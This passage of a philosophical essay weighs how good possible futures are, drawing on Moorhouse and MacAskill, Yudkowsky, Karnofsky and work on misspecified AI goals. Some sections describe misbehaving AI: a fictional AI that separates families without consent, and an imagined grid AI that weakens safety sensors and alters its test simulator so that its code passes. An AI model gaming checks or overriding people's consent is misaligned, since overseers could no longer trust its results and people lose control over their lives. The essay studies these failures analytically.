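The AI in the story is not allowed to touch anyone's mind, but one reader observed that it changes people's desires on a large scale through the companions it creates. Another was most horrified that the settlers would be too happy to choose to reunite once they could. When a reader asked what Stephen would think a decade later, someone answered that he would think like a "wirehead", a person who gets pleasure from direct stimulation of the brain. Asked whether that was bad, a third reader said it was bad for the mind that had died to create the wirehead, but not for the wirehead himself.

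An easygoing liberal can reply that everyone's preferences come partly from an upbringing they didn't choose. If we ignored every desire that other people had shaped, hardly any would be left. A more promising rule would discount satisfaction only when someone changed people's desires to fit existing conditions, especially if those people would have objected beforehand. The rule would count against the AI on Mars, but it is harder to apply to children whose parents designed them to be content, since the children had no earlier preferences.

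If De Brigard is right about status quo bias, people may refuse a strange new world because it would replace the life they know. Once they had settled there, the same bias would make them reluctant to leave. Neither their refusal nor their later contentment is then very good evidence of how valuable the world is. Their contentment does at least suggest that they aren't suffering, which matters a great deal to anyone whose main concern is to avoid terrible futures.

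### If value has an upper limit

On a bounded view, no future can exceed a certain amount of value. If common-sense utopia already comes close to that limit, settling all the galaxies could add only a little, and it would be foolish to risk extinction for it. People could also waste most of their resources and still do well, because a very large civilisation can approach the limit even if it uses each galaxy badly.

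Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded views don't work out this way. First, the limit might apply to the value of the whole universe, which is vast, may be infinite, and probably contains many other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total by only a tiny proportion. Because a smooth curve is almost straight over a very short stretch, each additional galaxy that humanity used well would add about as much value as the one before. The view would be linear in practice, and common-sense utopia would again score almost nothing.

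To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes and be low enough for humanity to get near it. Such views can violate stochastic dominance, which means they can favour one prospect over another even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some.

Someone who accepts that drawback must also decide how to combine good things with bad ones. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the limit to the result. Separate aggregation applies one limit to the goods and another to the bads, then adds the two values. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the methods by asking whether humanity should produce 10 units of good with 1 unit of bad, or 5 units of good with none.

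To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose each unit of good covers half of the remaining distance to an upper limit of 1. One unit is then worth 0.5, five are worth about 0.969 and ten about 0.999. If bads follow the same curve downwards, one unit of bad is worth −0.5.

| Method | 10 good and 1 bad | 5 good and 0 bad | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 9 net units, worth 0.998 | 5 net units, worth 0.969 | 10 good and 1 bad |
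| Separate | 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 | 0.969 | 5 good and 0 bad |

The result doesn't depend much on these numbers, because five extra units of good add little value near the limit, while the first unit of bad has its full effect. Separate aggregation favours the future without bads whenever the first unit of bad lowers value by more than the extra good raises it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a view on which it lowered value by less would be implausibly insensitive to bads.

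They find separate aggregation the more natural of the two methods, but under it tiny amounts of bad can remove most of a large civilisation's value. Suppose one unit is the amount of good in a common-sense utopia around a single star, so that this utopia scores 0.5 and just counts as mostly great. Now suppose humanity fills almost every star system it can reach with good things, so that the goods are worth almost exactly 1. One star system's worth of bads would lower the total to 0.5, and two would lower it to 0.25. Ten would lower it to about 0.001, barely better than extinction, although almost everything in the civilisation is good. More good things can't make up for this, because their value is already almost at its limit.

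The problem is worse if the worst possible future is much further below zero than the best one is above it. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, enough suffering would outweigh any amount of good. But a lower limit also has strange consequences, because in a world already close to it, anything else bad would count for almost nothing. Separate aggregation could then justify adding any amount of suffering for a small gain in good.

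Separate aggregation is therefore fussy mainly about large civilisations. A small society has fewer places where suffering can occur, so someone who held this view could prefer common-sense utopia to a large civilisation with a few terrible places.

Joint aggregation is also easygoing about large civilisations, since a future could contain a significant share of bads and still be mostly great. But it leads to a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. If a future contained a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things, they would cancel out and leave the future no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future mostly great. It is hard to believe that such a small addition could matter so much.

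Low-limit views that remain easygoing thus face the problems with difference-making, and also scale tipping if they use joint aggregation. They may also favour extinction because of how they weigh suffering.

### Putting suffering first

Many people think that agony is worse than joy is good. Views that give priority to suffering extend this judgement to the future as a whole. The most extreme is strict negative utilitarianism, on which only bad things count. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that if a bounded view limits the value of good things but not the badness of bad ones, it approaches strict negative utilitarianism as that limit approaches zero.

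A milder version is enough to change priorities. In an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill, the best feasible future scores 1, common-sense utopia 0.8, extinction 0 and the worst feasible future −10,000. Turning a guaranteed common-sense utopia into the best feasible future would gain 0.2. Replacing a 1 in 50,000 chance of the worst future with the same chance of extinction would gain just as much. If people could reduce the risk of the worst future by more than 1 in 50,000, they should do that before trying to improve a utopia.

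On the same numbers, these views may favour extinction. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future would cancel out a near-certainty of the best one, and at any greater risk, extinction would be better than letting the future continue. The argument therefore strongly supports the claim that terrible futures are worse, but gives less support to the claim that a flawed utopia is good enough. On strict negative utilitarianism, any utopia with some suffering is worse than an empty world.

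It also conflicts with easygoing liberalism. A free society may allow some suffering because preventing it would interfere with people's choices, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say this could be a grave mistake if suffering should weigh very heavily. One reader of Yudkowsky's story thought the AI's failure to do anything serious about suffering was far worse than its separation of men and women. Another noted that people could abuse each other physically and emotionally despite the AI's safeguards.

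Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to think that there is no limit to how bad suffering can be. However bad a dystopia is, it seems that someone could always make it twice as bad by making it much larger or the suffering more intense. This is plausible, but if doubling the size of a dystopia makes it much worse, doubling the size of a flourishing society should arguably make it much better. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to how good happiness can be, but not to how bad suffering can be, has to explain the difference.

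A person who is unsure about all this might try to average the views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal weight to three. The first is linear and gives common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001. The second limits both good and bad, and the third limits only the good, and both give it 0.8. The average is about 0.53. They then compare two options:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
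|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Averaging the scores this way makes the safety-focused option far better and the upside-focused one much worse than extinction. But the method assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which doesn't follow from the views themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the method has an absurd consequence. Astronomers learned around the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. By this method, someone who heard the news should have given the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight when comparing options of a known size.

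One statistical method adjusts the views so that each one's scores have the same spread across possible outcomes. It rates the safer option slightly higher than the upside-focused one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the views in pairs, matching each pair on what the two views seem to agree on. For example, the linear view and the one that limits only the good agree about how bad suffering is, so they use the same scale for suffering for both. This makes the upside-focused option look much better than the safer one. They draw no firm conclusion about which method is right.

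The simple average favours the safer option mainly because of the 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If that became an additional chance of extinction, the upside-focused option would score 0.7 and beat the safer one at about 0.53. Someone certain of either bounded view would still choose the safer option, by about 0.77 to 0.7.

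## The case that a good future would frighten us

People judge futures partly by imagining them, whether they would settle for a modest utopia or want something better. Yudkowsky thinks this makes them favour the wrong ones. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he argues that a much better future would shock anyone who arrived in it without time to adapt, precisely because it was better. If he is right, people who design a future to reassure themselves will probably design a disappointing one.

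### Why improvement would shock

Yudkowsky considers how the past seems to people now, as well as how the present would seem to Franklin, who would probably approve of it and still find it frightening. Yudkowsky finds films from the 1940s and 1950s far more alien than recent films set centuries from now, since in a film from 1950 a man may slap a woman. In the sixteenth century, people set cats on fire for entertainment. He says people looking back see absurd conditions give way to normal ones, such as equal rights and a large middle class, whereas people who lived under the old conditions would presumably have seen the reverse. This is his answer to the possible objection that these examples only show how disturbing the past was.

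He thinks a good outcome would itself be frightening, even if the utopia had no dark secret and nobody had used evil means to reach it.

People's preference for the present over the past is weak evidence of improvement, though, because they tend to regard whatever they grew up with as normal. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, the Controller is as sure of progress as anyone today, and he tells a group of boys that their ancestors were stupid to reject reformers who offered to rid them of strong emotions. Franklin is a better example because he would judge the present by standards he already had. But Yudkowsky can only guess at Franklin's verdict, and some of Franklin's disgust might be justified. If factory farming is as bad as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, Franklin could be noticing a wrong that people now overlook.

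### A better world to be out of place in

Yudkowsky came to this view partly by trying to write fiction. He thought it self-indulgent to build a world that suited him but might not suit others, so he tried to invent a better world in which he would be as out of place as Franklin would be today. Whenever he thought of an idea that offended him but was arguably good, he added it. He never deliberately made the world worse.

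One of these ideas was to get rid of textbooks. In this world, talking about science in public is as rude as telling someone how a film ends. This offended Yudkowsky, who cherished the idea of science as public knowledge. Yet the finished world appealed to him more than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to look "sober and safe and sane". He started to think that abolishing textbooks might be a good idea, and that personal competition, which once appalled him, might be a legitimate motive. He also wondered whether his older, safer vision was mainly good news for people in constant danger of death or injury, and less suited to the everyday lives of people who were not so frightened.

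This is one author's report of his own reactions, and he gives some reasons to distrust them. The world was so seductive that he had to work to resist it, and he suspects that picturing a better future in too much detail is emotionally unwise. He couldn't invent a second world that shocked him as much. He also picked only ideas that already seemed arguably good, so the exercise can't show how often a shocking idea turns out to be good.

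Yudkowsky's next essay, *Building Weirdtopia*, turns this exercise into a method. He observes that utopias and dystopias both confirm the moral views people started with. A libertarian would love to live in the utopia and hate to live in the dystopia, but would feel vindicated by both. He therefore suggests writing down a third world, a "weirdtopia", that fits neither category. Any surprising idea will do for a novel, but someone who wants to learn about good futures needs a weirdtopia that is at least arguably better than the utopia. He completed the example about science and left other subjects to his readers, who supplied the last two weirdtopias in this table.

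| Subject | Utopia | Dystopia | Weirdtopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Everyone over nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics | People find science boring and possibly treasonous | People keep science secret to avoid spoiling the surprise, and nearly everyone has made revolutionary discoveries alone |
| Government | Nobody starts violence, and debate and voting settle the rest | A tyrant or small clique holds power through corrupt elections | A random person is president each year without knowing it, and their remarks become law after their term |
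| Economy | Trade is efficient and anyone can easily start a business | Trade barriers and corporate abuses hold down living standards | Wealth is shameful because people should live well by their wits, with few possessions |

The readers' suggestions show that it is much easier to make a world strange than to make it better. The random president is funny, but it is hard to see how that would improve government. One reader described a suggestion about sex as "pretty much my idea of Hell". Another thought Yudkowsky's own sexual utopia, in which nobody feels jealous and sex in public is as ordinary as eating in public, was already a weirdtopia. The same world can reassure one person and shock another, so there may be no single kind of future that would frighten all of us.

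Yudkowsky doesn't recommend looking for a good future by asking what would be frightening. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he warns that the vast majority of possible changes lead towards disorder, and that very few discomforts come from things getting better. He also calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs.

### Why ideal worlds sound dull

Yudkowsky supports his complaint about reassuring utopias with a passage from George Orwell's essay "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun", which Orwell published in 1943 in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman. Orwell thought Charles Dickens was almost the only modern writer who could describe happiness convincingly. The poor Cratchit family in *A Christmas Carol* enjoy their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat, and readers believe in their happiness because it is incomplete.

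Orwell thought every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. H. G. Wells imagined a world without war, poverty, disease or overwork. Everyone would like to abolish these things, but Orwell doubted that anyone wanted to live in Wells's world. Jonathan Swift attacked human society brilliantly, but the wise horses he admired in *Gulliver's Travels* are dreary. They have no quarrels, insecurity or passion, and seem rather glad to die. Yudkowsky uses the horses to show how dreary an ideal world becomes when writers try to make it comforting and safe.

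Orwell himself thought instead that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only by contrast with something worse. When most people were poor and overworked, they pictured heaven as a place of endless rest with streets of gold. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. On this account, a utopia sounds dull because readers can't feel relief when it is permanent. Making the utopia more frightening wouldn't solve that problem unless the fear sometimes lifted.

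Orwell also believed that fascism came partly from a desire to avoid a world that was too rational and comfortable. Someone who assumes that a good future must be alarming could be open to the same temptation.

Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, treats dullness as one of three common faults in descriptions of utopia:

- They sound dull because they leave out conflict. People find meaning in overcoming challenges, and they often become friends by enduring something together or by joking at someone's expense.
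- They sound homogeneous because a detailed picture has to show particular ways of life. Each way of life appeals to only a small part of the population, so a world where everyone follows it feels totalitarian.
- They sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they can't easily name. An invented world is much simpler than the real one, so something always seems to be missing.

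Nozick made a similar point about homogeneity in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He listed dozens of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Henry Ford and the Buddha, and asked whether one kind of life could really be best for all of them.

Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a novel about an ideal community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, sport or whatever else they like. He agrees that each sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement for most people, but he still pictures fake smiles and half-hearted games of tennis. When he learns that the community raises children collectively, forbids personal thanks and has a code of self-control, it starts to sound to him like *Brave New World*.

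Karnofsky thinks Huxley produced the same effect on purpose. Huxley's society has peace, great wealth and advanced technology, which ought to make it a utopia. But the state engineers and raises all the children, romantic choice has disappeared, and people talk woodenly about how horrible strong emotions are. A character called the Savage demands the right to be unhappy. When the Controller points out that this includes the right to hunger, cancer, typhoid and torture, the Savage claims them all. Karnofsky suspects that this sort of dystopia "writes itself", because readers of any detailed utopia already worry that it is dull, homogeneous and alien.

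If so, a reader's revulsion is weak evidence against a fictional society, but it doesn't follow that Huxley's society is good. The Savage's demand for typhoid is absurd, but he also wants poetry, freedom and goodness. A government that denied people those things would wrong them, even if a novelist made it sound appealing.

### How much change people will accept

Karnofsky collected the most appealing utopias he could find, wrote some of his own, and surveyed several hundred people about them online. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. In the best-scoring one, people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy or sell anything and choose their children's education. Technology and wealth let everyone afford what they want, and everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Its top ranking surprised Karnofsky because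 respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he wrote that focused on government scored very badly.

The winning description includes wealth, friendship and happiness as well as freedom, so its score doesn't show that people liked the freedom in particular. A version without happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, which suggests that freedom had some appeal of its own. But people in that version could still do whatever they wanted, and respondents may have assumed that this included having enough money to do it.

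People agreed much more about single improvements. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored at least 4.5. People seem to agree more easily on which evils to remove than on how everyone should live afterwards. Research in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States found that most participants' ideal societies fell into four types: modern and green, primitivist, futurist and religious.

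Karnofsky builds the conservative end of his spectrum of utopias by removing things people agree are bad. He starts with a world exactly like the present but without cancer, then removes other diseases, hunger, violence and racism. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. They might be in a stupor or relive one perfect moment forever, with no memory of the past to make it boring. Many people would call this a dystopia.

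Between these extremes, he describes a safe and comfortable society where people make and enjoy very ambitious art, games and science. The audience for one work might live through fifty years of a fictional life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart, and then walk into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right song. The creators would call the whole experience a "song". Most of today's careers have some counterpart there, and people still fail, get jealous and make fun of each other.

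The main difference in a slightly more radical version is that nearly everyone has become calmer through meditation and similar practices. They suffer less when they fail and envy each other less. These changes are hard to object to, but to Karnofsky this version feels a little more dull, homogeneous and alien. Perhaps envy and disappointment add something valuable to life, or perhaps the description makes a better world sound worse. We can't tell which is true from the feeling alone, and other readers may not share it. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends a short story that he expects to sound utopian to some people and dystopian to others.

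### Too small and too familiar

A utopia can also appeal to people and still be much too modest. Bostrom once imagined the great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas as an advantage. They would have been right, but they would have missed most of what is good about being human. People who plan a utopia today may be making the same mistake about minds far larger and lives far longer than their own.

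One philosopher who shares this worry distinguishes concrete utopias, such as a heaven where angels sing hymns and families reunite, from sublime ones, such as an eternal union with God that no finite mind can understand. Concrete utopias tend to be the present with its problems removed and its best parts extended, so they repeat the apes' mistake. Sublime utopias avoid that mistake but can become so vague that nobody has a reason to want them. The philosopher suggests starting from the best moments of people's lives and imagining much more in the same direction. Those moments show that life can be at least that good, and a brain that runs on about 20 watts is unlikely to have reached the limit of what is physically possible.

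This worry differs from Yudkowsky's because his Franklin understands enough of the modern world to be offended by it, whereas the apes understand too little of human life to take offence. The philosopher expects that people would recognise a real utopia as good if they fully understood and experienced it, but allows that human values might be too limited for this. If people can't care about experiences much deeper than their own, a vastly richer future might not be much better by their standards.

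That suggests judging a future by whether people who fully understood it would approve. But coming to understand it can also change what they value. Yudkowsky's approval of his invented world grew as he imagined it, and he couldn't be sure whether he was learning something or being seduced.

### What fear can reveal

Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that good futures are frightening. To conclude that a reassuring future is probably disappointing, he also needs to show that good futures are frightening more often than other futures are.

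Some invented figures show why. Suppose there are 200 possible futures very different from the present, and only 10 are very good. Suppose 9 of those 10 would frighten people today, and so would 152 of the other 190. With these figures, a future picked at random has a 5 per cent chance of being very good. A frightening future has a 9 in 161 chance, or about 5.6 per cent, so fear is almost uninformative. A reassuring future has a 1 in 39 chance, or about 2.6 per cent, so reassurance is a bad sign.

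If good futures and other futures were equally likely to frighten people, neither fear nor reassurance would be evidence of which kind we faced. If good futures were less likely to frighten people, fear would be a useful warning. Yudkowsky's remark that very few discomforts come from improvement doesn't settle which is more likely to frighten us, because good futures could be rare and still be frightening more often than the others. He gives no estimate of how often a disappointing or terrible future would seem reassuring. His argument is therefore a good reason not to reject a future merely because it is frightening, but a weaker reason to distrust one that isn't.

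It helps more to ask what people are afraid of. Most people would agree that hunger, violence and permanent death are harms. Yudkowsky says he leans towards "a loud and scary Future", but only so long as nobody dies permanently. By agreeing on which harms to avoid, people could rule out many terrible futures without agreeing on an ideal one. But they would not rule out a comfortable future that wastes most of its potential, because it contains none of those harms.

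### Who may choose

If the best futures would frighten most people, most would probably vote against them today. Someone who was sure they had found such a future might then feel entitled to impose it. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't justify this, because people who were wrong about the future could use it just as easily. The AI that sent Stephen Grass to Mars also expected the people who objected to be happier later.

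The novelist Milan Kundera saw totalitarianism as partly a dream of paradise. In his account, its rulers end up building a small gulag next to Eden for the people who stand in the way. Karnofsky mentions the similar fear that aiming at utopia leads people to excuse any amount of violence, and replies that strong views about present-day policy carry the same risk. That is partly true, but someone who expects a perfect future to last forever can justify far more violence than someone who wants to change next year's laws.

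In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky hopes that people will improve the world slowly, through many separate decisions, and he doesn't think anyone should choose a whole utopia in advance. Someone from 300 years ago might be horrified by the present, but might have felt fine about it after living through each change. He points out that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, yet people who want to be monogamous generally face no pressure not to be. He thinks people are "entirely justified" in resisting a very different world if they haven't gone through the steps that led to it.

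Gradual change can make people accept a bad future too. In what Bostrom called a whimper, a civilisation drifts away from what people value, and each step might seem harmless to those who take it. Karnofsky's method is safer if some people can refuse each change, as they can with monogamy, because others can then see how both ways of life turn out.

Karnofsky's most elaborate proposal builds this in. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to the two extreme utopias and the two intermediate ones. They choose a door and a rule for reconsidering. One person might remember a password that brings them back at any time, while another might forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years. People live long enough to try each door about twice, for 60 to 70 years at a time, and anyone can design a new world to add to the list. Karnofsky finds this arrangement more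 satisfying than any of the four worlds in it.

In the waiting room, people can judge a future by living in it instead of reading a description, which avoids much of the problem of utopias seeming dull and alien. This method works less well if a world changes what people want. Someone who returned after ten years of constant pleasure might go straight back, and we would learn little from that choice about how good the other worlds were.

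Living separately wouldn't resolve every disagreement either. Someone who wants to keep most of the galaxies wild and someone who wants to fill them with flourishing lives can't both get what they want. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a society on course for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Its members could put off the decision about the galaxies, but anyone who wanted to start settling them now would have to accept the delay.

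## How a well-meant goal can produce a disappointing future

The maker of the AI in Yudkowsky's story wanted people to be happy, a goal few would object to. Yet the AI broke up families, because none of his 107 precautions forbade it. Anyone who builds a powerful system or founds an institution meant to last could make the same mistake by giving it a goal that leaves out something they care about. How much they would lose depends on how much of the omitted thing could disappear and how much everything else is worth without it.

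### Why a missing value disappears

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. Real contracts almost never cover every situation that could arise, but people manage because a wider structure outside the contract helps to fill the gaps. A gardener paid to keep a lawn perfect knows, without being told, that he shouldn't poison the neighbour's dog for digging holes. An AI might not know this, or might know it and have no reason to act on it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into systems that could fill such gaps as people do.

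In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens when an AI's goal leaves out some of what a person cares about and nothing makes up for the omission. The person cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum level. The person can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI, and gives it a proxy goal that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

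If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose the robot stopped while an omitted attribute was still above its minimum. It could still raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, so it would not have finished. The robot only has to have another use for the resources that sustain the omitted attribute for this to happen, even if it has no aversion to the attribute itself.

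Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, the measure that the system optimizes. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly while the proxy keeps rising. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

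By these formulas, the best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below 0, the system ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for diversity and wellbeing. The community loses two things it cared about but keeps a total of about 14.1, or 71 per cent of the best.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising an incomplete proxy can make the world arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if attributes contribute to value and use up resources separately, and if each attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, as people get more of it. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough. For any level of value, however bad, there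 is some minimum for that attribute that would let the robot push the world down to that level.

In this model, attributes affect each other only by competing for resources. In practice, a value missing from the goal may still help to achieve it. The story's AI had learned from old tales that unearned wealth makes people miserable and hard work does them good, so it left the settlers on Mars without industry to make them rebuild science and technology themselves. Challenge was not part of its goal, but survived because it makes people happier. A value that survives only because it is useful is no longer safe once the AI finds a better method. Marriage also makes people happy, but the AI could create companions who it thought would make them happier.

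### What makes the result disappointing or terrible

Suppose an AI has ten units of resources to divide between comfort and self-direction, meaning people's ability to run their own lives. It must maximise comfort but leave at least one unit for self-direction, so it gives nine units to comfort and one to self-direction.

If value is comfort multiplied by self-direction, the best division is 5 and 5, which is worth 25. The AI's division is worth 9, or 36 per cent of the best. But suppose value is the square root of comfort plus the square root of self-direction, so that each is worth having without the other but extra units of either matter less and less. The best division is then worth about 4.47 and the AI's is worth 3 + 1 = 4, or 89 per cent. The result also depends on the minimum:

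| Minimum self-direction | Share of the best value if the two multiply | Share if their square roots add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 85% |
| 1 | 36% | 89% |
| 2 | 64% | 95% |

All these futures are comfortable. Whether they are nearly ideal or nearly worthless depends on the minimum and on the theory of value. None is terrible, because self-direction never goes below zero.

Now suppose the AI can get extra resources by forcing people to work, so that self-direction falls to −15 while comfort rises to 25. If comfort still counts by its square root and each unit of self-direction below zero subtracts 1, the total is 5 − 15 = −10. That is worse than an empty world, even though the AI's goal is still to maximise comfort.

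How bad the future turns out therefore depends heavily on what the goal leaves out. Omitting goods such as novelty is more likely to lead to a disappointing future, because an AI that ignores novelty can at worst remove all of it. Omitting suffering or survival can easily lead to a terrible one. An AI that ignores suffering can keep creating more of it as long as that serves its purpose, and an AI that ignores survival may kill people to use their resources for something else.

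Consent and attachment are harder to classify. People who never form close friendships miss something good, but people who lose a husband or a daughter also grieve. People who are never asked for their consent may be content with the result, or they may be prisoners. In the story, the AI's goal prevents the worst of this. The AI aims to make people happy, which gives it a reason to keep grief short, and it separates families only because it expects the settlers to recover within about a week. An AI that aimed to maximise scientific output would have no such reason to limit grief.

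The 107 precautions act like the minimum in the example. The maker deliberately left consent off the list. He understood that people can be wrong about what will make them happy, so he didn't let their objections stop the AI. That reasoning makes sense for a doctor advising a reluctant patient, but it is very dangerous when applied to an AI that can move half of humanity to another planet.

A 108th precaution against separating families might not have helped much, because the AI would still have looked for the happiest arrangement the precautions allowed. It might have sent each family a set of irresistible companions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar problem with an imaginary AI that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated safety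 tests. Most cuts happen because sensors detect danger and shut equipment down, so the AI makes the sensors less strict. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Precautions can also be harmful. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society too anxious to avoid moral mistakes might become overbearing and stifle the freedom it needs to improve.

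### When one flaw spoils the rest

The comfort example is much more worrying if values multiply than if they add. Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The factors might be happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones would then score badly because it lacks diversity, and so would a world of happy, varied, engineered drones, because it lacks autonomy.

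With five factors, futures score about 0.03 on average. Three quarters score below about 0.034, but a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If that is the best feasible future, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good.

The result depends heavily on multiplying the factors and on assuming that they are independent. The table compares three cases. In the middle case, all five factors always have the same value, as they might if a society wise enough to get one thing right would get the rest right too.

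| How the five factors combine | Average value | 99.9th percentile | Share of futures at least half as good as that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Always equal and multiplied | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Independent and averaged | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

Using the 99.99th percentile, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's formal definition, lowers the share from 1.5 to about 0.6 per cent if independent factors are multiplied, and from 69 to about 62 per cent if they are averaged. So the choice between multiplying and averaging affects the share far more than the choice of percentile does.

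A single flaw can remove most of a future's value. If four factors are 0.95 and one is 0.05, their average is 0.77, but their product is only about 0.04, little more than the value of the average future. People in that future could look at four of the five aspects of life and find almost nothing wrong, even though their world had achieved less than a tenth of the best feasible value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication partly by analogy with individual lives. They consider someone who has loving friends, a comfortable home and good physical health but suffers from severe depression, and think this person's wellbeing may be much closer to the typical level than to that of someone for whom everything goes well. The analogy works for depression because depression makes it hard to enjoy anything else. It works less well for someone who never learns to appreciate music, who misses a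 real good but can still enjoy friends and food just as much. Some values probably multiply and others add, so the size of the loss depends on which value is missing.

The model also assumes that each factor is as likely to be terrible as excellent, which ignores people's efforts to improve them. If people could keep every factor above 0.5, with all values from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, the average future would score about 0.24 instead of 0.03, which is much better but still far from the best. Since no factor can be negative, the model leaves out futures worse than extinction.

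### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky makes a similar claim without the numbers in *Value is Fragile*. He thinks the future must inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. Otherwise it "will contain almost nothing of worth". To support this, he imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind that doesn't get bored finds one extremely good experience and repeats it until the end of time.
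- A mind that values feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything real feels that it has made discoveries, found love and helped friends, but has done none of these things.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals wouldn't see them as a mistake, because it would judge them by its own standards. Humans evolved a particular kind of boredom that makes them want novelty for its own sake. Most minds that simply pursued a goal would explore only while they expected to find something better, and then repeat the best thing they had found. He claims that losing any one of several values would ruin everything, though not that this is true of every value.

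The futures Yudkowsky describes are dull rather than frightening. A mind in one of them might feel wonderful for billions of years, yet an observer today would see almost nothing worth preserving. If Yudkowsky is right, a disappointing future could be worth about as little as extinction, even on views on which the number of galaxies doesn't matter.

His own story only partly fits this claim, because life on Mars doesn't seem worthless even though the AI's goal omits several important values. The ban on tampering with minds is much of the reason. The imaginary minds in *Value is Fragile* pursue their own faulty goals, whereas the settlers still have human values. They get bored, want their love to be real, and are conscious. They can pursue much of what the AI left out, especially after it has gone.

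One critic of the essay agrees that it is hard to write down what people want, but doubts that every small error would destroy nearly everything of value. The critic points out that Yudkowsky's examples all involve a particular kind of error, which removes one entire value and leaves the others intact, whereas an AI might have a roughly correct idea of every value.

The comfort example shows how much the type of error can matter. Suppose a future's value is comfort multiplied by self-direction, and the AI has the right kind of formula but gives comfort 60 per cent of the weight instead of 50. It will choose 6 units of comfort and 4 of self-direction, which are worth 24, or 96 per cent of the best possible value. Now suppose the AI instead treats value as a weighted sum, with 51 per cent of the weight on comfort and 49 per cent on self-direction. A unit of comfort then always counts for slightly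 more than a unit of self-direction, so if no minimum is set for self-direction, the AI will provide only comfort and the future will be worth nothing. Its weights are closer to the truth than in the first case, but its formula leaves out people's need for both goods at once.

Another participant in this debate argued that the fragility of value depends partly on what the AI does with its goal, which people had overlooked by treating fragility as a property of values alone. Fragility here means how much the outcome changes when somebody gets the goal slightly wrong. A single AI that maximises a fixed formula can turn a small error into a large loss, while many weaker systems that people can correct might do much less damage with the same error. Two people who agree completely about what is valuable will therefore disagree about whether value is fragile if one has the single AI in mind and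 the other has the weaker systems.

Fragility makes it more important to correct mistakes, but it doesn't show whether people can correct them in time. The critic suggested comparing how quickly people can correct AI systems with how quickly the systems gain influence.

### Goals that an AI learns

AI developers rarely write a formula for what people value. In one common method, people repeatedly choose between two of an AI's outputs, and a neural network learns to predict their choices. The developers then use its predictions as the reward when they train the AI. The critic of fragility found this kind of learning encouraging because an image generator can learn from photographs to produce convincing human faces, even though nobody has ever written down exactly what a face looks like. Perhaps an AI could learn human values in the same way.

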